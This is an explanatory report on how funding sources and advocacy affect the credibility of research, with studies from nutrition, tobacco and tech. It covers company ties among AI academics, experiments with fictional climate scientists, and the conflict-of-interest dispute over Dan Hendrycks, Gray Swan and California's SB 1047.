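*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two team members read each article's abstract and conclusions without knowing who had written or funded it. They called a conclusion favourable if both agreed that it suggested a health benefit, or the absence of an expected harm, and said nothing negative about the drink. Another team member classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. One member of the team worked for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that campaigns on food, but the blind coding made it hard for anyone's views to bias the count.

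Only 111 of the articles named a funder. The team compared those funded only by industry with those that had no industry funding, and left out articles with mixed funding. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) puts the two groups at 24 and 52 articles respectively. In studies that tested a drink on people or human tissue, none of the 16 funded by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 without industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable conclusion rather than an unfavourable one were 7.61 times as high with industry funding. The confidence interval ran from 1.27 to 45.73, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest effect to a very large one.

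Later work suggests the true figure is nearer the low end. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no significant link between funder and conclusion in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, but 32 of the 40 company-sponsored trials (80%) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials (64%) that declared other funders. The ratio of those shares, 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

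Like Bero and Grundy, Lesser and colleagues argue that personal biases tend to cancel out, while a sponsor's money consistently biases research in one direction. They cite a study of trials in the *British Medical Journal*, in which authors' financial interests were associated with biased conclusions but their other competing interests were not. This is some of the most direct evidence for treating financial interests differently from other biases. But personal biases cancel out only in a field that employs people on both sides, and AI safety may not be such a field.

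### How a sponsor can influence findings

American tobacco companies influenced research by choosing which questions to fund. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how the companies set up a research council that gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The companies did pay for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

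*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies, like companies in other industries, practise industrial distraction, which means funding research that moves attention from the product to something else, often the people who use it. Such research may be sound and even important. A later study by the same researchers, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of this in 295 papers on social media from leading journals. It found company ties unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in papers about the dynamics of the platforms. That fits the theory, but the study could not show that company money had changed what anyone researched.

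Evidence on whether companies influence the choice of research questions in AI is mixed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. But only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers were about high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical advice and misinformation. Company priorities cannot explain why universities neglected these problems almost as much. Donors who support AI safety also fund much work on testing and controlling models, so companies and their critics may favor some of the same topics.

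A company that controls the data researchers need has influence even over those who take none of its money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Social Science One, a programme through which Facebook promised data to academics. The researchers waited almost two years, and several papers were finished before anyone noticed that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings Facebook had identified. Nothing suggests this was deliberate, but the academics had no other source to check against. In a later project on the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. The papers did not mention these measures, so their reviewers could not allow for them. AI researchers depend on companies for computing power as well as data, and the outside evaluators that companies pay to test their models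 need access to those models.

Selective publication is harder to detect because the evidence is unpublished. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company had suppressed research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also discuss a paper by Facebook staff reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned certain organisations, but they knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed. If a company tested twenty useless measures at the usual 5% significance threshold, it would have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success, and readers who saw only that result would be badly misled.

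The choice of statistical test can also matter. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention values below 0.05 count as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta researchers once accepted anything below 0.1 as evidence that the platform improved well-being. In the election project, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for having tested many outcomes raised the p-value to 0.076, and the paper treated the effect as not significant. The correction was good practice, but the research on benefits did not meet the same standard.

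Philosophers of science call it industrial selection when a company funds scientists who already agree with it. In one case that Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite, drug companies supported heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Those researchers often became prominent, and their methods became more common. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that only 21% of authors had a company tie, but a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. This concentration could mean that companies reward friendly scientists, or that they keep working with the most capable ones.

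The prospect of a company job can influence researchers who have never taken company money. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024), in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia. Many saw their careers as insecure and expected to have to move between universities and companies, so they thought it important to stay on good terms with industry. Some had changed their research plans to match what companies wanted. Governments encouraged this by favouring research with industrial partners. But the interviewees were describing how they chose topics, and a researcher who picks a topic to please a future employer may still report the results honestly.

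### Company ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla made the first well-known count of company ties among AI academics, which is now mainly of historical interest. They listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched the professors' published CVs and websites for money or jobs from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a grant or award at any point in a career as funding. The wider category of "any tie" also included company money for graduate study and any past work for a company, including an internship.

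| Group | Professors | Company grant or award, where known | Any company tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

People often repeat the 97% figure without mentioning that it excludes 16 professors who had published too little about their funding to classify. One line about an internship was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a record full enough to rule out a tie, so excluding the unknowns probably inflates the percentage. With them included, 65% of the ethics group had a known tie. The table also shows that professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have received company funding than AI professors in general, so it gives no evidence that companies were singling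 out ethics researchers.

Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 position papers on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had an author who had ties to a company at some point. They did not check whether those ten papers were more favorable to companies than the other seven.

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with that of the tobacco industry, which had also increased its funding when public opinion turned against it. They acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives, but nothing similar exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the influence was deliberate. They added that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is much harder to establish than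 harm from a cigarette. They chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because computer scientists who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them. The comparison may have made those readers more attentive, but their disgust at tobacco companies is not evidence about the effects of Google's funding.

Company money can bias research against a technology company as well as in its favour. When the Campaign for Accountability published a report on Google's payments to academics, Google questioned the work because Oracle, a business rival, was one of the group's funders. Lesser's team had met the same problem in their drinks study, where one sponsor stood to gain from bad news about a competitor's product.

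More recent counts cover many more papers but in less detail. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. They used a computer search to sort authors' affiliations into companies and other institutions. Nearly 28% of the papers had at least one author at a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Fewer than 3% had only company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with universities.

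Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest. This definition covers a Google engineer writing about Finnish grammar but misses a professor who has a large Google grant and lists only a university address. They did not examine whether the papers' findings favoured companies. They note that the field's main association does not require its conference authors to declare conflicts, and they suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

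Industry-funded papers are also cited more often. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 reached a high citation threshold, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited other industry-funded papers. More computing power and better-known authors could explain much of the gap, but a legislator's adviser who starts with the most cited work will still read a disproportionate amount of industry-funded research.

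The influence of company funding on policy writing is less well documented. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) alleged that a prominent policy paper had authors with undisclosed company ties, but one case cannot show how common such ties are.

### Evidence from news coverage

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways in which AI companies might influence regulation, including lobbying, private meetings, officials taking jobs at companies, sponsorship of research and "speculative studies" that lack scientific rigour. Two members of the team read each of 100 news articles and noted which of these it described. They recorded 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

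These figures depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Seventy-five came from Reuters and were published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The readers also found the patterns hard to identify. Before discussion, the two readers of each article had chosen the same patterns for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another pair might have settled them differently.

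News reports are good evidence that a meeting or job move took place, and they can show which arguments companies use in public. They are poor evidence of how often such things happen, because reporters write about what is new and companies do not announce private pressure. They also seldom show whether a law would have been different without the lobbying. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* quotes a comment that the team "cannot draw a causal relationship" between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

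Another weakness of the classification is that it treats the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a narrative companies use to justify capture. The team found this claim in 16 of the 100 articles. But some regulations do stifle innovation, and an economist with no company money could make the same claim after studying the data. The list also covers only companies, although safety groups lobby and meet officials too. A reader who wanted to compare the two sides would have to code the safety groups' activities in the same way. Birhane's own laboratory receives grants from several foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and part of the Omidyar Group, so the question she and her colleagues raise about companies' influence also applies to the laboratory's funders.

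### The case for company funding

Defenders of company money argue that nobody else can pay for some of the research. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, MIT IDE's summary of an article in *Science*, says that companies dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled staff. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, while US federal grants for research on misinformation came to $267 million over four years. Most of Meta's money presumably went on products, but even 1% of it would exceed the public grants. An academic who refuses all company help may have to study small or outdated models, and the results may not apply to the models a law is meant to cover.

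Even strong critics of company funding would keep some ties between universities and industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate the two completely, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their ideas reach real products. Abdalla and Abdalla would allow company money for technical problems but want people who study the social effects of a company's technology to be financially independent of that company. Technical and social research are hard to separate in AI safety, where a technical test of a model may decide whether a law applies to it.

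Defenders can also point out that companies publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic has described how people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, to develop malware and to run networks of fake social media accounts. Publishing this went somewhat against the company's interest. Strauss and colleagues give such reports less credit because company disclosures concentrate on malicious users and rarely discuss harm from ordinary commercial use. A report about criminals damages a company less than a report that its product harms customers who use it as intended.

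Company researchers also find harms in their employers' products. Facebook's own staff studied Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health, but the public learned of the work when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. At Google, according to a Reuters report that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, managers told scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their papers. Timnit Gebru lost her job there in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper was published and became one of the best-known criticisms of the technology, but few employees would want to publish if it meant losing their jobs. These cases suggest that people can place considerable trust in company scientists' findings when they reflect badly on the company, but should ask who had to approve the favorable ones.

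### No comparison of conclusions on AI regulation

No published study appears to have compared conclusions about AI regulation by funding source. Existing counts of company ties record affiliations, funding, topics and citations, but not whether a paper supports or opposes a law. They would not count a grant from Coefficient Giving or another safety donor as a tie, and there seems to be no separate study of how such grants affect findings. Claims that money from companies or safety donors has biased research on AI laws therefore rely on evidence from other fields or on individual cases.

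Researchers could adapt Lesser's method to fill the gap. They would collect studies on a question such as the costs and benefits of making companies test their models, then use the same blind coding. Deciding what counts as favourable would be harder than it was for milk, because a testing rule can help one AI company and hurt another. The coders would have to judge each proposal from each sponsor's point of view.

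The team would also need enough studies by people who take neither company nor donor money, because a gap between company-funded and donor-funded papers would not show which group was biased. These studies would give a rough baseline, though many of their authors might still hope to work for an AI company or a safety group.

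## Experiments on whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Many scientists stay out of policy debates because they expect people to trust them less if they take a side. Communication researchers have tested this by inventing a scientist, varying what he says and asking people how credible they find him. These experiments don't measure how much credibility a speaker deserves. Most concern climate change, and none of those described here featured an AI safety researcher.

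### A fictional climate scientist on Facebook

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans online and introduced them to a fictional Dr Dave Wilson. Some read that he was a climate scientist, others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts, assigned at random:

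1. a recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million
2. information about the risks and effects of climate change
3. the pros and cons of two policies
4. a call for action that named no policy
5. a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants
6. a call to build more nuclear power plants

Participants rated Wilson on nine qualities, three each for competence (expert, competent, intelligent), integrity (trustworthy, honest, sincere) and goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring about society). They also said whether they thought science or personal politics motivated him, and how much they trusted climate scientists or weather forecasters in general.

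Only the nuclear post significantly lowered Wilson's credibility. Its readers thought he was less competent and less trustworthy, though a summary from Massey University says they still thought his view came from his reading of the scientific evidence. Support for research funding did not change.

Dislike of the policy explains the reaction to the nuclear post better than the post's specificity does. Just over half of Americans polled in 2014 opposed new nuclear plants, and the coal post was equally specific but did no measurable harm to Wilson's credibility. A press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), had nevertheless concluded that Americans are more likely to object when a scientist endorses a specific position. Kotcher and colleagues also wondered whether readers suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power.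 Critics express a similar suspicion about AI warnings when they call the proposed rules regulatory capture.

The other results do not rule out a small loss of credibility from advocacy. If the groups were equal in size, about 206 people read each post. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

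Wilson's advocacy was also mild. One of Kotcher's co-authors explained in The Conversation that participants saw only a post promoting an interview, and that the posts were not openly partisan. Wilson was an older white man, which may have given him more freedom to speak out than a woman or a nonwhite scientist would have. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The team did not test opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience, according to a report in Eos.

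Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings in a commentary published with the study. But he warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say or do anything without considering the consequences for themselves, their colleagues and their audience. In *Scientific advocacy*, Schmidt and Donner (2017) linked the risk to whether the audience shares the values behind the advocate's position.

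### Hand-washing signs and compulsory flu shots

A second experiment by Kotcher's team, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), tested the importance of the policy more directly. The team surveyed 2,453 American adults in late 2015. Each read a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger, another also proposed a law to warn the public, and a third proposed a law to regulate or compel. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the strict one was to require every American to get a flu shot each year.

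The team later found errors in its data and published new figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only described the danger.

| Topic | Law to warn the public | Law to regulate or compel |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.38 (significant) |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |
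| Severe weather | +0.28 (significant) | +0.26 (significant) |
| Climate change | +0.30 (significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Only the flu mandate significantly lowered Wilson's credibility, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In three of the eight comparisons, proposing a law raised his credibility. The effect of advocacy on a scientist's credibility therefore seems to depend on the subject and on how much the law would require of people.

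The answers about Wilson's motives suggest why. Readers believed more strongly that he wanted to persuade the public when he proposed a law, whichever law it was. But those who believed this did not find him less credible, and on flu and climate change they found him slightly more credible. Readers of the flu mandate were less likely to think that he wanted to serve the public and more likely to attribute the article to his political views. Of the six motives, the belief that he wanted to serve the public was most strongly linked to his credibility on flu. However, participants rated his motives and his credibility in the same survey, so some may have disliked him first and then assumed that his motives were bad.

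An earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues describe, found that people's expectations of scientists also affect trust. People who believed that climate scientists aim to persuade trusted a persuasive message more than people who believed that climate scientists aim to inform. If AI safety researchers are like climate scientists in this respect, they have a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to avoid what Pielke called stealth advocacy.

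### Trust, objectivity and agreement

Surveys that ask about advocacy in general find strong support for it. *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 884 members of the public in the two countries and 1,107 climate scientists. One of the researchers reported more of the results in a Scientific American article, *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates*. Seventy per cent of Germans and 74% of Americans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies, but only 51% and 62% supported them advocating carbon taxes. Most people did not want them to join protests. American scientists were more cautious than the American public, and 59% of them said scientists should advocate particular courses of action.

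Cologna and colleagues also found that openly supporting climate policies made a scientist seem less objective, but not less honest or trustworthy. Objectivity is not among the nine qualities in Kotcher's scale, so his experiment could have missed this effect. The scale does include concern for society, which advocacy might well increase. A scientist could therefore keep the same average score while seeming more concerned for society but less objective, which would matter to a legislator who wants a neutral estimate of a risk.

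Cologna also worked on *The Communication of Value Judgements* (2022), which reports two experiments in German-speaking Switzerland. In the first, 367 people read one of two tweets by a fictional Professor Keller. In one tweet, Keller said that higher carbon taxes were an effective way to limit climate change, and in the other, Keller said that the internationally agreed goals were too weak and urged the government to raise the taxes. Average trust was 4.35 out of 6 for the first tweet and 4.22 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second tweet made Keller seem slightly less objective, however.

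The participants' own views mattered much more. Those who supported a carbon tax trusted Keller more whichever tweet they read, and a difference of one standard deviation in support went with a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations in trust. The second experiment, with a more representative sample of 819 people, found the same pattern for carbon taxes and for renewable energy subsidies.

Three features of the Swiss experiments limit what they can show. Every climate tweet recommended a policy, so the experiments had no neutral scientist for comparison. The researchers did not assign participants' views on carbon taxes, so trust in climate scientists may have led people to support the tax rather than the reverse. The researchers also excluded participants whose average ratings were at least two standard deviations from the mean (64 people in the second experiment), which may have removed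 some of the people whom the advocacy annoyed most.

The most recent of these experiments did have a neutral version. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 996 Dutch adults surveyed in January 2025. Everyone read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. The neutral version gave only facts. In the advocacy version, the professor told readers to remove their tiles, said that he had removed his own, and suggested that the government could help pay for greener gardens. The article appeared with either a bar chart or a photograph, and the choice of image made no significant difference.

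van Sebille and colleagues had predicted equal credibility, but the advocate scored slightly higher (p = 0.005). The difference was small, since average ratings in all four groups lay between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. He gained most on sensitivity. Advocacy also divided readers a little. People who worried about climate change tended to find the advocate more credible than the neutral professor, while those who worried least tended to find him less credible. The article did not make readers feel more inclined to change their gardens.

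This is weak evidence about much more controversial proposals, such as a legal limit on AI training, because few people object strongly to plants. Nearly everyone rated the professor highly, which left little room for the ratings to rise. The advocate's article was also longer and more personal, so his story about his own garden may have won readers over more than his advice did.

### What scientists fear

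*Advocacy* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025), a study from the University of Amsterdam and a British consultancy, examines why scientists worry about advocacy. It draws on 2018 interviews with 47 experts on climate change, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Six worked mainly on communicating climate science, and the rest were natural scientists. Some interviewees feared that political values would bias research, or that people would suspect such bias. Others thought that scientists abuse their position when they campaign on subjects outside their expertise. Supporters of advocacy said that scientists have a duty to warn the public and to correct people who misuse evidence.

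Experiments with invented scientists can show whether readers suspect bias, but not whether years of campaigning change how a real scientist designs a study or reads an ambiguous result. Messling and colleagues also distinguish credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, who are the people able to judge the quality of the work. A safety researcher might keep the public's trust but lose the trust of the machine learning researchers whom a legislator's staff would call for a second opinion.

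### The penalty for taking money

People react more consistently to researchers' financial ties than to their advocacy. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, randomly assigned hospital clinicians to read one of two descriptions of a fictional antidepressant study. Clinicians whose description disclosed that the lead researcher had several conflicts of interest rated the study 31% less credible and were less likely to recommend the drug. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* describes earlier experiments in which disclosing industry funding lowered the perceived quality of research and trust in the researchers.

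Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, compared how financial and other interests affect trust in research. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists. Respondents read about the findings of nine studies, most of them in economics, and said how much they believed each one. They then learned of an interest the author might have and said how this changed their trust.

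| What people learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee from an interested company | −44% |
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
| The author earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company | −36% |
| The author earned $400,000 as an expert witness for the government | −21% |
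| The author belonged to a political party and had given its candidates more than $10,000 | −17% |
| The author had already written a book taking the same position | −12% |
| A company supplied the data but gave up its right to review the paper | +12% |

Making the fee one hundred times larger reduced trust in the author by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this is more consistent with a belief that money biases people's reasoning than with a belief that researchers sell their conclusions. Giving the data's owner a right to review the paper reduced trust more than any fee did. A third-party evaluator that lets an AI company review its report before publication might therefore lose more trust than one that only takes the company's money.

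A safety researcher who has long argued for regulation resembles the book's author, for whom trust fell by only 12%. One who campaigns for candidates may be closer to the party donor, since losses varied widely around the 17% average. Trust fell by 32% for a Republican donor who found that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, more than the 27% average for financial interests. It did not fall significantly for a Republican donor who found that access raised earnings. People should react this way to a statement against interest, and the result suggests that a safety researcher who reported that a feared danger was small would be easier to believe than one who reported that it was large.

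The book argued that higher taxes help growth, and the public trusted its author 19% less whether the new paper agreed with the book or contradicted it. Economists trusted the author 5% less when the paper agreed with the book and 4% more when it didn't. The economists' reaction makes more sense, because a paper that contradicts its author's own book goes against the author's interest. But economists were less strict about studies in their own specialities. Financial economists trusted a study of a trading strategy 15% less when its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, while economists who study competition between firms trusted it 36% less. The competition economists were the more lenient group when the study was about supermarket mergers, their own subject. AI researchers may likewise be too forgiving of company ties that are common in their field.

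Barrios and colleagues counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% reduction and "seriously" less trust as 50%, so the order of the interests is more reliable than the exact percentages. The participants also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest, and the questions drew attention to each one. Kotcher's participants saw a single post and had no earlier rating to revise, so his results cannot be compared directly with the 27% average for money. Comparisons within the Barrios survey, however, suggest that financial interests usually reduce trust more than a previously stated position does.

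People may also report more distrust than they act on. Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Leuz and colleagues of a database that selects important new research for family doctors. Disclosing an author's conflict of interest reduced a paper's chance of inclusion by 7% to 16.5%. Barrios and colleagues think these figures understate doctors' doubts, because people hesitate to exclude a powerful colleague's paper.

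A fall in trust can also understate how much less a paper with a conflict is worth to readers, because many of them suspect a conflict before they learn of one. Suppose they would give a paper without a conflict 60 points for trust and one with a conflict 35, and expect 40% of papers to have one. Before they know which kind they are reading, they give it 50 points. Learning of a conflict lowers this to 35, a fall of 30%, but the paper is worth 42% less to them than one without a conflict. If r is the fall in trust and λ (lambda) is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict, the formula is

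discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers discount papers with conflicts of interest by 39% on average. A critique in ProMarket accepts the logic of the measure but says its assumptions need more thought, including a central one, λ, the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. If r, the drop in trust after a disclosure, is 30%, the discount is 30% when readers expect no conflicts and 68% when they expect them in 80% of papers. In the AI debate, each side already assumes that the other has hidden interests, so a small drop in trust after a disclosure could mean that listeners had already discounted the speaker.

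### From climate scientists to AI researchers

The results for nuclear power, flu shots and carbon taxes all suggest that people trust advocates who propose policies they already like. This is probably the finding that applies best to AI. A safety researcher who asks AI companies to publish their test results might lose little credibility, while one who asks for a ban on training larger models might lose more. This prediction is based on other subjects, and it could be wrong if the public likes the ban.

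Many of the people who warn about AI work for companies that make it, whereas climate scientists generally do not build coal plants. van Sebille and colleagues describe research by Attari and colleagues in which a scientist lost much credibility, and support for the scientist's recommended policies fell, when people learned that the scientist had a large carbon footprint. Listeners might react in the same way to an Anthropic employee who calls advanced AI dangerous and helps to train it. But Beall and colleagues note a well-established finding that people trust speakers more if they seem to act against their own interests. The same employee might gain credibility by supporting a law that would cost the company money, or by giving up shares to leave, as Jacob Coxon did.

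Public trust in different speakers on AI has probably changed since the early surveys. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that in June 2018 a majority of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, which was true of no other group in the survey. Americans also trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than governments to manage it. The survey's example of a non-governmental organisation was OpenAI, which is now one of the companies governments are trying to regulate. The questions were also about who should develop and manage AI, and people may trust a university to build a system without believing its professors' warnings about extinction.

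Legislators may judge advocates differently from the public. *The Communication of Value Judgements* suggests studying policymakers separately, because its participants were ordinary citizens. Legislators hear the same witnesses repeatedly, have staff who can check earlier claims, and may value a witness for supplying arguments for a vote they already intend to cast. A safety researcher at a hearing can also expect opponents to respond and someone to ask who funds the researcher, neither of which happened to Dr Wilson in the advocacy experiments.

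Researchers could test this by adapting Kotcher's design. They would show legislative staff the same evidence about an AI model, attributed to an academic, a safety nonprofit or a company employee, and vary whether the speaker also endorsed a bill and whether an opponent attacked the speaker's funding. They would need to ask about objectivity as well as trust, and include at least one bill that the staff disliked.

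## California's SB 1047: Dan Hendrycks, Gray Swan and the interests of the bill's opponents

In 2024, California's legislators debated Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. People on both sides of the debate had financial interests in AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, promoted the bill while he owned part of Gray Swan, a company that might profit from it. Investors with money in nearly 100 AI companies campaigned against the bill, and a famous professor who opposed it did not mention her own start-up.

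### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. No publicly released model was that large at the time. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million.

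Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year.

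If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

### How a safety group came to help write it

Outside groups can sponsor a bill in California, which usually means they help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks founded and runs. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. The progressive group contributed the idea of a public computing cluster for researchers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and relied largely on anonymous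 supporters for his account.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, explained its origins on a podcast in May 2024. Policymakers, including Wiener, had been contacting the Center for AI Safety, which wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work than a charity is allowed to. Wiener then asked the sponsors to help turn his outline into a bill. Calvin said they gave technical advice but that "Wiener and his staff made the final call" on what went into it. The bill's critics thought this understated the Action Fund's role.

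### The charge against Hendrycks

On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication that covers technology and politics, ran an article by Brandon Gorrell alleging that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. The argument went as follows:

1. Hendrycks's nonprofit set up a lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill and, in Gorrell's view, wrote it "in all but name".
2. Hendrycks defended the bill online and testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July.
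3. He was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that was developing AI safety products but had not yet announced itself.
4. The bill required outside audits of the largest AI models.
5. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July with two products, called Shade and Cygnet.
6. If the bill passed, AI companies might buy such products to comply with it. Hendrycks could then profit from a market he had helped create, and his company could gain power over the industry by setting the standard for a safe model.

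The audit requirement is weaker evidence against Hendrycks than it first appears. Earlier versions of the bill only required a new state body to create an "optional" scheme for accrediting auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) made audits compulsory from 2028, and described this in its analysis of 18 June as one of its own amendments. The sponsors may have welcomed the change, and Hendrycks testified for the bill two weeks later. But if he had designed the bill to create customers for Gray Swan, the earlier versions would probably have made audits compulsory.

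Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble those of an accounting firm such as PwC. He said an auditor would check whether a company had followed its safety plan, not whether its tests were good enough, and that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need data from a testing tool like Shade, so Gray Swan could sell to the audited companies without doing audits. This is a reasonable point, because the bill required developers to test their models and adopt safeguards, and a company that sells tests and safeguards would probably gain from that even without an audit requirement.

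Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July, six days after the article. It took no position on the bill, said that its business model did not depend on it, and promised never to become "an AI compliance auditing company". It also said that Hendrycks would divest his "entire financial stake" to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without shares. The promise about auditing still allowed Gray Swan to sell testing tools to companies covered by the bill. The divestment was a better answer because it removed Hendrycks's share of the profit from any product.

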